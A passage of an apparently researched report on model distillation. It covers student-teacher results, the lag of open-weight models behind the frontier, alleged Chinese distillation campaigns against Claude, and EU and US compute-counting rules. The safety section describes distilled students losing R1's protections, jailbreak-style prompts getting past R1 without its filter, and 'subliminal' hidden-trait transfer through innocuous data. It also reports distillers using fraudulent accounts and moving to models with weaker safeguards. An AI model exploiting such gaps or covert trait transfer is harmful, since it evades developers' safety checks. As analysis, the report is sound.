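| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 28.9% | 32.4% |
| BFCL-Parity (calling software tools) | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 6.8% | 47.8% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 9.7% | 23.6% |
| FinanceAgent | 9.3% | 44.0% |
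| Average | 22.8% | 44.8% |

This is the best average for any model of up to 32 billion parameters that uses open training data and a base from the Qwen3 generation or earlier. The team did not look at the last five tests until it had settled on its method, and the student improved on all of them. That suggests imitation can teach more than the examples show, although some of the gain may come from learning to operate the testing software. The student is still well behind the larger models of 2026. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, though perhaps under different conditions.

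A thousand examples would not have been enough here. Increasing the number of records from about 32,000 to 100,000 raised scores by 7.7 points on a sample of SWE-bench Verified and 5 points on Terminal-Bench. The tasks had to vary, because scores stopped rising at 32,000 records when the team only collected more attempts at the same tasks.

If the final run used the same settings as the team's smaller experiments, it took at most 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP, up to a thousand times as much as s1. To find the recipe, the team also compared 95 sources of tasks by training an 8-billion-parameter model on each. At 160 GPU hours per model, this comparison alone took 15,200 GPU hours.

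Distillation also prepared the smaller model for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning applied directly to Qwen3-8B raised its average on three agentic tests only from 2.7% to 3.6%, since a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Fine-tuning on a teacher's records raised the average to 15.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 21.7%. The teacher cannot take over this later stage because the student has to generate the text itself, which, as Interconnects points out, accounts for most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

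### A stronger teacher can be a worse one

Raoof and colleagues tried five teachers on the same tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the tests, but its student averaged 11.9%, the lowest of the five, compared with 18.2% for GLM-4.7's student. One possible reason is that OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning from customers, so the records would lack the part a student learns most from. Google has since hidden Gemini's reasoning too, so the method used for s1 can no longer be repeated with Gemini. Open-weight teachers such as R1 and GLM-4.7 still show their full reasoning.

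The pattern also appears among open models, so hidden reasoning does not fully explain it. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than one with 32 billion. R1 was a poor teacher for a 3-billion-parameter student, and teachers from an unrelated model family often gave worse results. No simple rule based on size or family predicted the best pairing. These results show the capacity gap in written reasoning. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) adjust the teacher to the student. Standard distillation destroyed the teacher's ability to reason when they used it for this, so they developed a different method, which they report works better than choosing easier data or using a weaker teacher.

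Some doubt that the capacity gap matters much in practice. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) examines tasks that a small model cannot do without help. It recommends first checking that distillation improves on the untrained student, then choosing the better teacher if the candidates differ substantially. The two views are compatible if the failures come mostly from students that were too weak or from data that suited them badly.

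### Safety behaviour and hidden traits

A student model learns caution from its teacher only if the teacher's text shows it, and solutions to mathematics problems contain few refusals. DeepSeek's students missed most of R1's protections. An earlier version of R1 wrote their reasoning examples, before DeepSeek rewarded safe answers in the final stage of reinforcement learning. R1's other main protection is a separate filter that screens its conversations, which a student cannot copy by training on R1's text.

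Much of R1's safety comes from the filter. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 without the filter gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of ordinary test prompts and 85.9% of prompts designed to get around its safeguards. With the filter, these rates fell to 8.5% and 4.3%. Anyone who runs a student on their own hardware has to supply their own filter. The students may also differ in safety, since the 70-billion-parameter one started from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, whereas the 32-billion-parameter one started from a plain base model.

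Other habits do pass from teacher to student, even between model families. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a statistical test for identifying a student's teacher. The test detected the teacher of all 12 students that had learned from one of two reasoning models, but of only one in seven that had learned from a Llama model without long reasoning. On existing models distilled from R1, it was right in 26 of 28 cases. When the test had not been calibrated for a teacher, its accuracy fell from 83% to 61%, partly because of false detections.

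In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a kind of transfer between models that they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a student on the numbers, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes showed the same obsession, beginning an answer about its favourite animal with "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models.

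Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. This is probably because instructing or training the teacher shifts its behaviour in a particular direction, which leaves faint statistical traces in its outputs. Learning to reproduce those outputs shifts a student in the same direction only if it started with the same weights. If so, filtering the text for suspicious content would not help, because a reader could not find the traces.

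The 2026 paper disputes how general subliminal learning is, attributing it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, a developer who updates all the weights, as Raoof and colleagues did, would have less to worry about. The results on OpenAI's models are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

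Most student models in this section do not meet the shared-base condition. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3 but used R1's outputs to train Qwen and Llama models, and s1 was trained on Gemini's outputs. The condition holds when a company distils specialist models back into the base model it made them from, and it held when DeepSeek trained V3 on text from a version of R1.

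## How much distillation contributes to models near the frontier

Frontier capability is what the best current models can do. This standard keeps rising, so an unchanged model can fall behind. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 when it came out in April 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the top score was above 166 by late October.

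Distillation mostly helps a model trail the frontier, meaning reach a level that someone else's model has already reached, because the teacher model has to exist first. It is less help in setting the frontier, which means doing something no earlier model could. One possible exception comes from Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes the newsletter Interconnects. He recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and credits much of that to good internal distillation from Opus. But the Chinese developers accused of distilling from American models are trailing, usually by a few months, and the dispute is about how much further behind they would be without distillation.

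### How far behind the best open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest measurement, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, came out on 4 November 2026 and matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

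Lags at release have varied without a clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

Measuring the gap in days can make it look smaller than it is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index. That matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, but by the time GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model scored 60. Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026 and a gap of 8 ECI points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. In October 2025, it had put the gap at three months and 7 points. The two measures differ partly because the frontier advances in jumps, so the first closed model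 to pass an open model's score may pass it by several points.

The lag is longer in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity in October, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The lag was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

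The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is a product of its era, so one fixed set cannot fairly compare models across years. Lambert thinks that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes their models look a bit closer to the frontier than they are. For December 2026, a lag of three to seven months seems a fair range for public models. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

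### Similar scores from far less compute

The leading Chinese open-weight models have reached their scores with much less training compute than the closed models they match. Epoch AI gives these estimates for four models whose scores are within a few points of one another:

| Model | Released | ECI | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
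| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

Both Chinese models are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5, released about six months after GPT-5, came within two points of it with roughly an eleventh of the compute. Better algorithms explain part of that gap in compute. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, the rate cited earlier, six months of progress would account for a factor of about one and a half, which leaves a sevenfold difference.

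Distillation might explain the rest, but so might faster algorithmic progress, scores that overstate the Chinese models' ability, or errors in the estimates. Epoch AI labels both closed-model figures speculative. Some of the difference may also come from how well each company used its chips, since Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower.

### What Anthropic and the US government allege

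In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competing models. It said the three companies mainly targeted Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools, and that their rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

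In June it accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank. Then in September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies, some of them on a far larger scale:

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
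|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times the total that Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

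The US government made a broader accusation the same month. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

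Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, had already accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). SCSP notes that Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese government threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. None of these responses addresses the figures.

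The accusers have interests in the matter. Anthropic competes with the companies it names, and Cloutier and colleagues write that cheap open models close to the frontier would be disastrous for the profit margins of companies like Anthropic. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and says that people who overlook distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. The three agencies are responsible for national security and describe the campaigns as a threat to American technological leadership. The counts may still be accurate, but only Anthropic has the logs behind its figures.

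### From exchanges to training data

To estimate how much text the exchanges in the February allegations contained, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He thinks this is enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and he thinks a set ten times larger would be quite reasonable.

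The table adds the same calculation for Alibaba's exchanges from May to July, with two other datasets for scale.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students | 4.3 billion |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 billion |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February allegations | 150–400 billion |
| Alibaba, September allegations | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
| Kimi K2's pre-training data | 15.5 trillion |

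The Alibaba figure is probably too high, because the agencies described the total for all six companies as billions of tokens, and many exchanges in agentic work are short steps. At 1,000 tokens each, Alibaba's exchanges would total 151 billion tokens, still more than seven times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

Not every exchange became an example for a student model to imitate. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and also had Claude grade answers, filter data and write tasks. Alibaba used Claude to help build practice environments and internal software. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed them Claude's answers, keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. Much of this is ordinary research assistance, which can help a developer considerably without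 directly transferring Claude's abilities.

Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February too few to matter. He may have underestimated them, since 100,000 records of a stronger model at work doubled the average agentic score of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. But DeepSeek's models started from a much higher level, and the exchanges included grading and rewriting as well as reasoning. Lambert made his estimate before the September figures, which make the volume of data much harder to dismiss.

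### Does copying explain most of the capability?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. Such campaigns are good evidence that the companies value American models' output highly, but they do not show how good the companies' models would be without it. Measuring this would require training two versions of the same model, one with that output and one without, which only the developers could do.

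The agencies' list of DeepSeek's teacher models does not explain R1 well. The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after R1's release in January 2025. The oldest of the eight, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out that February, and GPT-5 came out in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, after the period the agencies give for the campaign. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept updating both models and released V3.2 in December 2025.

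GPT-4o existed early enough to be used in training R1, but it scored 9% on AIME 2024, so it cannot have taught R1 to score 80%. R1-Zero scored nearly as high without copying a teacher's reasoning. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, as Interconnects recounts, but the agencies' list does not include o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Moonshot's case is different, because Claude Fable 5 was available before Kimi K3. Raschka dates Fable 5's release to 9 June 2026, and K3 appeared in mid-July. Moonshot could have fine-tuned K3 on Fable's answers in those five or six weeks, but it could hardly have repeated the pre-training of such a large model in only that time. Most of what it learned from Claude before then must have come from older versions.

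The gap between the two countries has not followed the growth of distillation either. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's chart, the best Chinese model was about 26 ECI points behind the best American one in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025, when R1 came out. By November 2025 the gap had widened to about 9 points. Yet the agencies say that in 2025 more Chinese companies were distilling, and from better teachers. American companies were also scaling up reinforcement learning in that period, so the widening does not prove that distillation had little effect. SCSP warns that benchmark data cannot separate Chinese companies' own progress from what they gained by distillation.

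Lambert gives several reasons to doubt that copying explains most of the capability:

- Adding another model's output to a training pipeline is difficult, and sometimes makes the student worse. Controlled studies of students have found the same.
- The best models now need reinforcement learning at scale, which a teacher's text cannot replace. Chinese companies' published research shows that they are very good at this.
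- Gains are uneven. Distillation brings a large improvement in a skill for which the developer has no training pipeline of its own, and much less elsewhere.

His later essay, *The distillation panic*, gives another reason. Distillation is common across the industry. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly." Nvidia's Nemotron models draw heavily on Chinese open-weight models, and Lambert's institute distilled Olmo from a mix of open and closed models. Many developers have access to strong teachers, but few get within three months of the frontier, so something else must separate Moonshot from the rest. Lambert has a stake in the argument, since he builds open models with these methods and fears that a crackdown would hurt American researchers more than Chinese companies.

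Other evidence suggests that distillation does help. Anthropic says it found in its own experiments that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it does not say how large the gains were. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax probably would not have done this if using the newest model as the teacher made no difference.

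Distillation seems to have improved the post-training of these models, most of all in agentic coding, where it may have taken months off the time they needed to catch up. It is a poor explanation for the capabilities of their base models. The base models for R1 and Kimi K2 each took more than 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, and nobody has shown that American models generated most of the pre-training text.

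### The companies' own chips

Training on another model's answers takes little compute. Training a model like Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters for each token, once on 400 billion tokens would take 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 3% of the compute for K2's pre-training. That token count is the top of Lambert's range for Moonshot and MiniMax together. If most of a model's capability came from distillation, a company that lost many of its chips would not slow down much.

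Moonshot expects that losing all access to overseas computing power could stretch its usual six months between major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large-scale access by Chinese companies to advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot has not lost all access, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has reason to emphasise the damage. Still, the forecast implies that Moonshot needs a lot of compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning and experiments, however much it distils from Claude.

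Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". If so, both restricted hardware and distillation contributed to K3's rise, and their effects are hard to separate.

They are also partly interchangeable. Lambert describes an API, the interface through which customers' software queries a model, as a way to get more compute without buying chips. A developer can pay for a rival's model to write, check and filter training data, and save its own chips for training. This may be especially valuable to Chinese companies, which have more money than they can spend on chips. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, and concludes that export controls would limit distillation too. The calculation above suggests that training on the collected text takes only a small share of the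 chips a frontier developer uses, so controls would affect distillation much less than pre-training.

Access to chips is not sufficient to reach the frontier either. Amazon can easily buy chips, yet Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at release, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. One pair of models is weak evidence, but the difference is hard to explain by compute alone.

### Cutting off the teachers

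On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported what it called early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes a narrower version of the claim, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

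Anthropic has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, and it can count only the extraction it detects. Even a cut of this size would leave a lot of data. If Alibaba's exchanges fell in proportion, 1.5 to 15 million would remain over three months. The higher figure is close to the total for all three companies in February. The quality of the data may matter more, because a student model learns most from complete reasoning. Distillers can also switch to a different teacher model. Anthropic says that Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which it thought had weaker safeguards.

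The first sign of an effect is the delay of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that Zhipu, or Z.AI, had planned to release in November. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Z.AI said a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like models three to four times that size. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

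Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, is weak evidence that Moonshot can do without Claude. It came out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement with a shorter lag than K3 had in the summer, but Moonshot had probably collected most of the model's training data before the safeguards took full effect. Models whose post-training data dates from after October will be a better test, and should begin to appear in the first half of 2027.

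The chip rule complicates that test because it took effect only five weeks after the announcement, so if Chinese models fall further behind, either restriction could be the cause. The pattern of the decline might help identify which. Losing access to a teacher model should do the most harm in agentic coding and reasoning, the skills the companies took from Claude, even for developers with plenty of chips. A chip shortage should delay releases and hold back pre-training, which would affect performance across all subjects. If the lag stays near three months despite both restrictions, the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy will be hard to defend, unless the companies have found other teachers.

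A longer lag in 2027 might not last, either. Lambert repeats an argument from Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, that companies dependent on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Cutting them off from distillation would widen the American lead at first, but might force them to develop those techniques themselves.

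## What compute counts include and leave out

Suppose Moonshot trains its next model on text it collected from Claude, keeps the text private and releases the model in the EU. Moonshot should then count the compute Claude used to write the text, but not the compute Anthropic used to train Claude. This follows from an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

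The AI Act itself gives much less detail than the guidelines. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the cumulative compute total to all activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

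### The EU annex

The general rule, in paragraph 116, is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. They should always include whatever directly contributes to updating its parameters. The Commission did not attempt a complete list, because training methods change too quickly, but it did decide several specific cases:

| Compute used for | Counts towards 10^25? | Paragraph |
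|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | 116 |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | 117 |
| Training weights that the model reuses or merges | Yes | 118 |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | 119 |
| Training a distillation teacher | No | 119 |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | 119 |
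| Evaluations, red-teaming and other diagnostics | No | 119 |
| Research that helps only through lessons people learn from it | No | 119 |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | 119 |

The provider counts every forward pass used to generate private synthetic data. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute used to generate all 100. Failed experiments do not count. Raoof and colleagues trained 95 small models to compare sources of agent tasks, and a provider could leave out such runs because they only helped people decide which tasks to use.

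The exemption for public data is practical, since synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other text on the internet, and a developer who downloads a public dataset cannot work out how much compute went into it. But the exemption does not require that someone else made the data. A developer could generate a dataset, publish it, train on it and leave out the generation compute, despite knowing the exact figure. It might not even have to publish the rejected samples, because paragraph 117 applies only when the data the model trains on is private.

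The compute used to train a model's weights counts toward any new model built from them, whether a developer merges several models, averages them or uses one as a starting point. Paragraph 118 does not specify how to count compute when the merged models come from the same base. Counting the base model's compute once seems the sensible reading, since it was trained only once.

A provider that distills a model from a teacher counts the compute used to run the teacher but not the compute used to train it. For teacher-written text, this follows from paragraph 117. The annex does not mention running a teacher to produce probabilities, but the general rule should cover those forward passes because they contribute to the student's capabilities. A developer who trains on the answers of a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train may therefore stay well below the threshold, whereas starting from that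 model's weights would put the developer above it from the outset.

This difference could matter for reinforcement learning too. Suppose a company pre-trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. It then distils the result into a fresh copy of the base model. In the most favourable case Liu and colleagues found, this takes a fiftieth of the original reinforcement learning compute, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Because the annex excludes the teacher's training, the fresh copy's compute count would be about 8.1 × 10^24, though it would have much the same skills. The Commission's broad view of what counts as one model probably prevents companies from lowering their count this way, as explained below.

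### Smaller models and the margin of error

Paragraph 115 gives a second, narrower definition of training compute for models without systemic risk, which counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Providers use the cumulative total to check whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, and the narrower count to check whether it has passed 10^23 FLOP, which indicates a general-purpose model.

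Training a one-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If a 30-billion-parameter model privately generated 2 trillion of those tokens, the generation took another 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The cumulative total is above 10^23, but data generation does not seem to contribute directly to parameter updates, so the narrower total stays at 6 × 10^22. Small developers therefore do not come under the rules merely because they used a large model to generate their data.

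Under paragraph 120, an estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. The duty to notify the Commission depends on the estimate itself, so a provider whose estimate is below 10^25 does not have to notify, but it should keep monitoring its compute during and after training.

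Providers can calculate total compute from the model's architecture, as in the 6ND formula, or from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how fully the provider used them. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of such estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, more than the EU's margin. They recommended that providers report both estimates and use the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together. But the Commission lets providers choose their method, so two honest providers could reach different conclusions about the same borderline model.

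### What the Commission's experts recommended

The Commission did not follow all of the advice in that study, which Erben and colleagues wrote for its Joint Research Centre. They proposed counting a computation if the answer to either of two questions is yes:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs specific to that model, which depend on the model's current state?

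AlphaGo Zero's self-play passes the second test because the program generated each position with the network it was training at that moment. Text written by a teacher model usually fails both tests, since other models could also be trained on it. Erben and colleagues would therefore leave out the compute used to generate that text, even when the developer keeps it private.

Erben and colleagues compare reusable synthetic data to human-written data, whose production nobody counts in FLOP. They also argue that the rules should treat a company that generates its own data the same as one that buys it. The text of the EU annex makes no distinction between the two, but a buyer may not know how many samples the seller discarded. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation, which suggests it should be counted. The Commission followed the recital for private data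 and exempted public data.

A single training method can use both reusable and model-specific data. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Other developers could reuse the prompts, answers and ratings, so the compute used to produce them would not count. The method also needs the probabilities that an earlier version of the model assigns to each answer. These are useless for training anything else, so the compute used to calculate them would count. Together with the training itself, that comes to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model. Under a separate proposal, providers would not have to track minor operations in detail if they add up to less than 20% of the total.

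Erben and colleagues reach nearly the same result as the Commission on distillation. They would count the compute used to run a fixed teacher, but not the compute used to train it. This fits their own test well for on-policy distillation, because the teacher scores text the student has just written. It fits less well when the teacher processes a fixed body of text in advance, because the stored probabilities do not depend on the student and another student with the same vocabulary could reuse them.

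The difference is larger for models assembled from existing weights. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, for a total of 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU annex, the total would include all ten training runs, or 10^26 FLOP if the models share no base. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could exploit their method to hide compute, though they know of no evidence that anyone does.

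### The industry's guidance

The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, deals mainly with more basic questions and has no specific rule for synthetic data or distillation. The Forum recommends counting every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, and leaving out calculations repeated to save memory. The Commission adopted both positions. The Forum would also leave out discarded versions of a model and allow approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

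If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains them further together, the Frontier Model Forum would count all of the computation toward one model. It would count a chat model and a separately trained safety filter as two models. The Forum also recommends that developers report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing every variant would be expensive. A company with many derivatives would report far fewer of them under that rule.

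*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes the Forum as representing industry interests and proposes a broader count. That count would include all the compute a project uses, except compute used to create open resources that already existed and compute for activities done only to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues advise against an exception for safety training, because it can also make a model more capable and the two effects are hard to separate.

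### State laws in the US

President Biden's revoked executive order did not count compute used to generate synthetic data, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. California's SB 53 does not mention synthetic data generation in its definition of a frontier model either. The compute counted toward the law's threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. A derivative's total therefore includes the compute used to train its base model, much as in the EU. The definition does not mention distillation, so the natural reading is that only the student's own training counts when it is trained from scratch.

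New York's legislature took a different approach in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. Training a smaller model on a larger one's output counted as distillation, even if that output was only text. Because coverage depended on the teacher's status and the student's own compute cost, nobody had to decide how much of the teacher's compute to assign to the student.

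Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, may not include the distillation clause, so the clause is not a reliable guide to current New York law. How Illinois's SB 315 treats a student model depends on that law's own wording, not on California's definition.

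### One student under each rule

To see how much these choices matter, suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter student from scratch on 10 trillion tokens. Of these, 2 trillion are private text that the developer selected from 20 trillion tokens generated by a 200-billion-parameter teacher. Training the teacher had already taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Computation | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
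| Training the student | 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Generating the text | 2 × 200 billion × 20 trillion | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | Given | 5.0 × 10^25 |

The rules combine these three figures differently:

| Rule | Counted compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU cumulative total, private text | 9.8 × 10^24 | Just below 10^25 |
| EU cumulative total, all generated text public | 1.8 × 10^24 | Well below 10^25 |
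| EU narrower definition | 1.8 × 10^24 | Above 10^23, so probably a general-purpose model |
| Joint Research Centre study | 1.8 × 10^24 | Well below 10^25 |
| California's SB 53 | 1.8 × 10^24 | Well below 10^26 |
| All three computations | 6.0 × 10^25 | Above 10^25, below 10^26 |

When the text is private, generating it accounts for 82% of the EU total. The student would have reached the threshold if the developer had generated another 500 billion tokens, an increase of 2.5%, or if the teacher had 205 billion parameters instead of 200 billion. A developer who buys access to a closed model does not normally know its size that precisely. With the 30% margin, the estimate is 9.8 × 10^24, but the true figure could be anywhere from 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25.

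If the developer had instead made the student by cutting down the teacher's network and training it further, the student would reuse the teacher's weights. The EU total would then include the full 5 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the finished model behaved much like the one trained from scratch.

The student would stay below California's 10^26 threshold even if the state counted all three computations. New York's original distillation clause would not have covered the student either, because the teacher is also below 10^26. With a teacher above 10^26, the clause would still have applied only if the student met a $5 million minimum cost. Training the student costs about $2.5 million, assuming an Nvidia H100 chip reaches 40% of its rated speed and costs $2 an hour, so the student could have met the minimum only if the cost of generating its data also counted.

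Outsiders rarely know how much compute went into generating a real model's synthetic data. Epoch AI leave it out of their estimates, so their figure of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5 is not a full EU count. To reach the threshold, Moonshot would have had to use another 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate data. A generator that uses as many parameters per token as Kimi K2 would produce about 66 trillion tokens of private text with that compute, more than four times K2's whole pre-training corpus. A much larger generator would reach the threshold with far fewer tokens, but K2.5 was probably below it on the EU's count too.

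### Does a student belong to its teacher's lifecycle?

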